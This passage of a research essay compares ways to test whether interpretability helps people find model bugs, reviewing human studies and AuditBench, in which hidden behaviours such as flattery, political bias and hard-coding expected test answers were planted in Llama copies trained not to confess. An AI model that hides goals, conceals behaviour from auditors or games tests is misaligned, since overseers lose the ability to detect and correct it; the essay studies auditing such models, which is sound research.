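The harm may therefore matter less in debugging than for people who use a model's predictions. An analyst working through a list of known failures already knows which inputs deserve attention, much like the participants who saw the message. Someone checking predictions without knowing which are wrong is in the same position as the participants who didn't see it.

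The experiments cannot settle this. The participants were lay people who received a flat fee for a single session, and the largest model had eight coefficients. Participants couldn't try out apartments of their own to see how the model's price changed. They only had to give a better price, which, as the researchers point out, doesn't show that they understood why the model was wrong. Diagnosing the bug would have meant saying that the model overvalues bathrooms in small apartments.

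The researchers, who were experts, found the bug by reading the transparent model's coefficients. They could easily see that the model put too high a value on extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the unusual apartments. The experiments, however, measured only what lay people did with the model.

The researchers also explain that they didn't use a deep network because it would have been more accurate than a simple model on many tasks, so they couldn't have separated the effect of showing the internals from the effect of accuracy. The control works best where a readable model can match an opaque one, and the transparent networks in the debugging literature rarely match their opaque counterparts.

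### Other studies of one model shown in different ways

Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024), in *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, compared people's decisions with a black-box model and with an interpretable one, accounting for what each person believed beforehand. Interpretable models could lead people to rely on them more than the available information justified. Overreliance also varied between models that the researchers considered equally interpretable.

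How researchers display a model may explain some of that variation. *What do we even know about interpretability?*, by Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, showed people the same model either as logical rules or as a score. For example, a model that says yes when at least two of three conditions hold can appear as "A and B, or A and C, or B and C", or as one point per condition with two points needed. People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers made the score look more complicated by using non-integer coefficients, people behaved much as they did with the rules. A comparison between a transparent and a dense model could therefore depend on how the researchers display the transparent one.

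A newer study found that showing people how a model works had little effect. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time of day, with a bonus for accuracy. The model added up one curve per feature, and about half the participants saw the curves. Of the 180 people who had to decide whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who had seen the curves chose it, compared with 60.2% of the others. Across all 280 people, the average error was 109 bikes for those who had seen the curves and 116 for the others (p = 0.09).

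These results are too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit or a modest harm. The 95% interval for the difference in choosing the model runs from roughly 11 points lower to 18 points higher. Bohlen and colleagues calculated they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect an effect on error as small as the one they observed. Participants saw the curves only once, before they knew they would have to choose, so some may not have studied them.

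Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, gave some participants true but useless information about a model. The model predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and that everyone else will pass. It was 93.7% accurate, slightly below the 94.8% it would have reached by predicting that everybody passes. All 83 participants saw the same eight predictions. One group saw only these, a second also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw the accuracy figures plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates.

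People who saw the most information followed 89.3% of the model's errors, compared with 75.3% in the other two groups. They also trusted the model more than people who saw the least. Nobody worked out the full rule, and only three people came partly close. None of the added information described the model's internals, so the result isn't evidence against showing people the rule itself, which would have exposed the discrimination immediately. But it is a reason for caution when asking people how well they understand a model or how much they trust it, since irrelevant detail can raise trust.

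### Four ways to test people on a planted bug

Correll and colleagues had planted the fault themselves, so they could check whether anyone had found it. Researchers who study debugging plant faults more systematically. Idahl and colleagues describe four designs from earlier work, all of which rely on a planted bug.

| Design | What people receive | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and trust | One model with a bug, with or without explanations | Naming the false reason, and not trusting the model |
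| Compare models | Two models with similar validation scores, one of them with a bug | Choosing the one without the bug |
| Identify and improve | A model with a bug, and a way to remove features or mark explanations as wrong | A higher test score after the repair |
| Contaminated data | A model trained on data of which part is corrupted | Finding the corrupted examples, and a higher score once they are corrected |

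Asking people to compare a model that has the bug with one that doesn't comes closest to controlling for capability. The two models can have similar validation scores because the validation data contain the same misleading cue as the training data, so the model that relies on the cue gets those examples right. People then have to use the explanations to tell the models apart. Since only one model has the bug, suspecting both doesn't help. The weakness of this design is that people know one model is faulty and will be right half the time by guessing.

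These experiments need a model that contains the bug. Idahl and colleagues planted the false rule about "movie" in their film-review classifier by removing every negative review containing the word from the training data, so that it appeared only in positive reviews. On ordinary reviews containing "movie", the model's accuracy was 47.5%, no better than guessing. Because so few reviews contain the word, even a drop this large would lower overall accuracy by less than 2 points.

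Two measures describe how strong such a cue is in the data. If n of the N examples contain the cue, its coverage is

c = n / N

and its productivity p is the largest share of those n examples that have the same label. The productivity of "movie" is 1, because all the remaining reviews that contain it are positive. Both measures describe the training data, and two architectures trained on the same data may learn the cue to different degrees.

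Some researchers plant bugs by damaging the weights directly. Idahl and colleagues note that this causes errors that ordinary performance measures reveal, so nobody needs an explanation to find the bug. This method would also be hard to use across architectures, since a weight in a dense network usually has no counterpart in a transparent one.

### One planted behaviour and many tools

In the most extensive recent test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a dense language model. The behaviours included flattering the user and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained some copies on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on invented documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to teach each copy not to confess. This gave 56 models, four for each behaviour.

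The investigator was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. Each combination of target and tool had 16 runs, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools did not use the model's internals. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned the target's replies. One tool gave the target unfinished text to continue (58.0%), another asked it to write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third gave it an opening to complete as its own answer (51.6%). Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

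Tools that read or changed a model's internals had mixed results, depending on how the researchers had trained the target models. The table compares the average result of five such tools with chat alone.

| How the behaviour was planted | How the model learned not to confess | Chat alone | Difference with internal tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Imitating evasive replies | 40.2% | +6.7 points |
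| Demonstrations | Imitating evasive replies | about 34% | about 1 point at most |
| Invented documents | Also penalising confessions | not given | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Also penalising confessions | not given | −3.8 points |

*AuditBench* tested all the tools on the same targets, so neither capability nor the choice of bug can explain the differences between the tools. This makes it a fair test of tools for dense models. The dense model's best result came from questioning it well, and transparent models would have to beat that result to show an advantage.

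The agent sometimes had the evidence and failed to use it. One target had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal values into features that people can often name, picked out features about the input and output formats of programming problems. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Another tool pushed the targets' internal values towards honesty, which often made them report faults they didn't have. The agent followed those false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. In the apartment experiments too, more information sometimes made people worse at finding the problem.

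Because the agent gets ten guesses, these success rates are hard to compare with a real investigation, where each wrong guess wastes time. The experiment also had no targets without a planted behaviour. Running the agent on the original Llama model and checking its ten guesses against each of the 14 behaviours would show how often ten guesses include a correct one by chance.

### Planting one bug in two architectures

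*AuditBench* varies the tool and keeps the model fixed. Testing whether transparency helps would require varying the architecture while keeping the bug fixed, which is harder than training two models on the same contaminated data. Koh and colleagues trained a transparent model and a standard network on bird images with misleading backgrounds. The standard network lost more accuracy when the backgrounds changed, so the same data had produced bugs of different strength in the two models.

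The strength of a bug has to be measured by its effect on behaviour, compared with a clean copy of the same architecture:

strength = failure rate on inputs with the cue, with the bug − failure rate on the same inputs, without the bug

Suppose both models fail on 55% of the photographs that contain the cue. If a clean dense model fails on 5% of them and a clean transparent one on 15%, the bug's strength is 50 points in the dense model and 40 in the transparent one. To make the strengths equal, the researchers could add the cue to more of the transparent model's training photographs until its failure rate reached 65%.

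Even two bugs of equal strength may not be equally easy to find. Suppose 40 of 1,000 test photographs contain the cue, and the bug causes 20 extra failures in each model. If the dense model makes 50 other errors and the transparent one makes 150, the bug causes 29% of the dense model's failures and 12% of the transparent model's. An analyst who checks failures in random order will need to see an average of 10 from the dense model to find three caused by the bug, and 24 from the transparent model. The capability gap makes the planted bug harder to find in the transparent model here, because more of that model's failures are ordinary errors.

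Researchers could deal with much of this by borrowing the control from the apartment experiments. For each architecture, some investigators would see the internals and others would only be able to question the model. The quantity of interest is then

(transparent, internals visible − transparent, internals hidden) − (dense, internals visible − dense, internals hidden)

where each term is the share of investigators who find the bug. The extra errors slow down both groups working on the transparent model, so much of their effect cancels. The cancellation fails if nearly everyone or almost no one finds the bug.

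Investigators would need the same amount of time for both models, and the same tools for questioning them. The tools for reading the internals have to differ, since a sparse autoencoder is useful on a dense network but may be pointless on a weight-sparse one, but researchers can put equal effort into developing them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the raw output of such tools was too long and noisy for the agent, so they refined the tools on 12 of their 56 models. The published success rates include those 12, so they may overstate how well the tools work. A cross-architecture study should refine the tools for both kinds of model, using bugs that don't appear in the final test.

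The study also needs clean models of both kinds, so that researchers can count false alarms. Suppose investigators report a background bug in 80% of the transparent models that have one and 60% of the dense models that have one, but also in 50% of clean transparent models and 10% of clean dense ones. They catch more of the bugs in transparent models, but they are much better at telling buggy models from clean ones when the models are dense, because the two rates differ by 50 points for dense models and only 30 for transparent ones. This could easily happen with a concept bottleneck, where investigators may suspect a concept named "forest" even if it does no harm. Some reports about clean models will be correct, because every model has bugs that nobody planted, so researchers would have to test each report on the model before calling it a false alarm.

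The usual method of planting behaviours in language models can also put the bug outside the readable part of a transparent model. Sheshadri and colleagues used LoRA, which makes a dense change to a network's matrices, so adding it to a weight-sparse transformer would fill in most of the zeros. In a language model with a concept module and a residual path, the new behaviour might settle in the residual, where nobody can read it. Experimenters therefore have to plant the behaviour under the same constraint that made the model transparent.

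A study would need more than a handful of bugs, because some are far easier to find than others. Using chat alone, the *AuditBench* agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs on one target that was sceptical of AI regulation. A study with two or three bugs could favour either architecture depending on which bugs the researchers chose.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Koh and colleagues planted a bug in both architectures but didn't ask anyone to find it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked people to repair planted bugs in readable models, with random edits as a control, but didn't give them the original dense network to repair. *AuditBench* uses fixed budgets, repeated runs and measured bug strength, but it includes only dense models.

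### Whether planted bugs resemble learned ones

A planted bug may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training, or may call for different tools. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this. They planted their behaviours with narrow training, which earlier research suggests alters a small and readable part of a network's internal representations, whereas ordinary training may spread a bug more widely. Their results also vary greatly with the method of planting. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of target and 22.2% on the hardest, though both kinds were given the same list of behaviours.

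The way a bug is planted can also favour a particular tool. Asking the target to continue unfinished text succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but helped much less on models trained on conversations. Because the tool resembled the document training, it may have brought out the planted bug more readily than it would a bug with another origin.

Three other papers add to the evidence from *AuditBench*. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how well interpretability tools reveal a planted behaviour depends strongly on the training method. A follow-up, *How to train your model organism* (2026), applies two such tools to models given the same behaviour through up to seven training recipes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with those that arise naturally.

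A comparison between architectures can ignore the artificiality of a shared bug only if that artificiality helps investigators equally in both models. The table above gives a reason to doubt this, because looking inside one dense model went from helping investigators to hurting them when the researchers changed the training. A transparent model could likewise come out ahead with one training recipe and behind with another.

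Planting the bug by altering the original training data would reduce the problem. Removing the negative reviews that mention "movie" leaves the remaining reviews as people wrote them, and a company that collected reviews carelessly could end up with the same gap by accident. Idahl and colleagues also discuss inserting a code word into each sentence, but this is less natural, and people are likely to spot it by reading the data. Transparent models often need training from scratch anyway, so at a small scale removing reviews would require little extra compute. Planting the bug in several ways would show whether the ranking of the two architectures depends on the method.

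Researchers could also include a bug that both kinds of model learned on their own, such as the errors on long Python lists that Gao and colleagues found in weight-sparse and dense transformers. They would know that both models have this bug, but not how many other bugs the investigators had missed.
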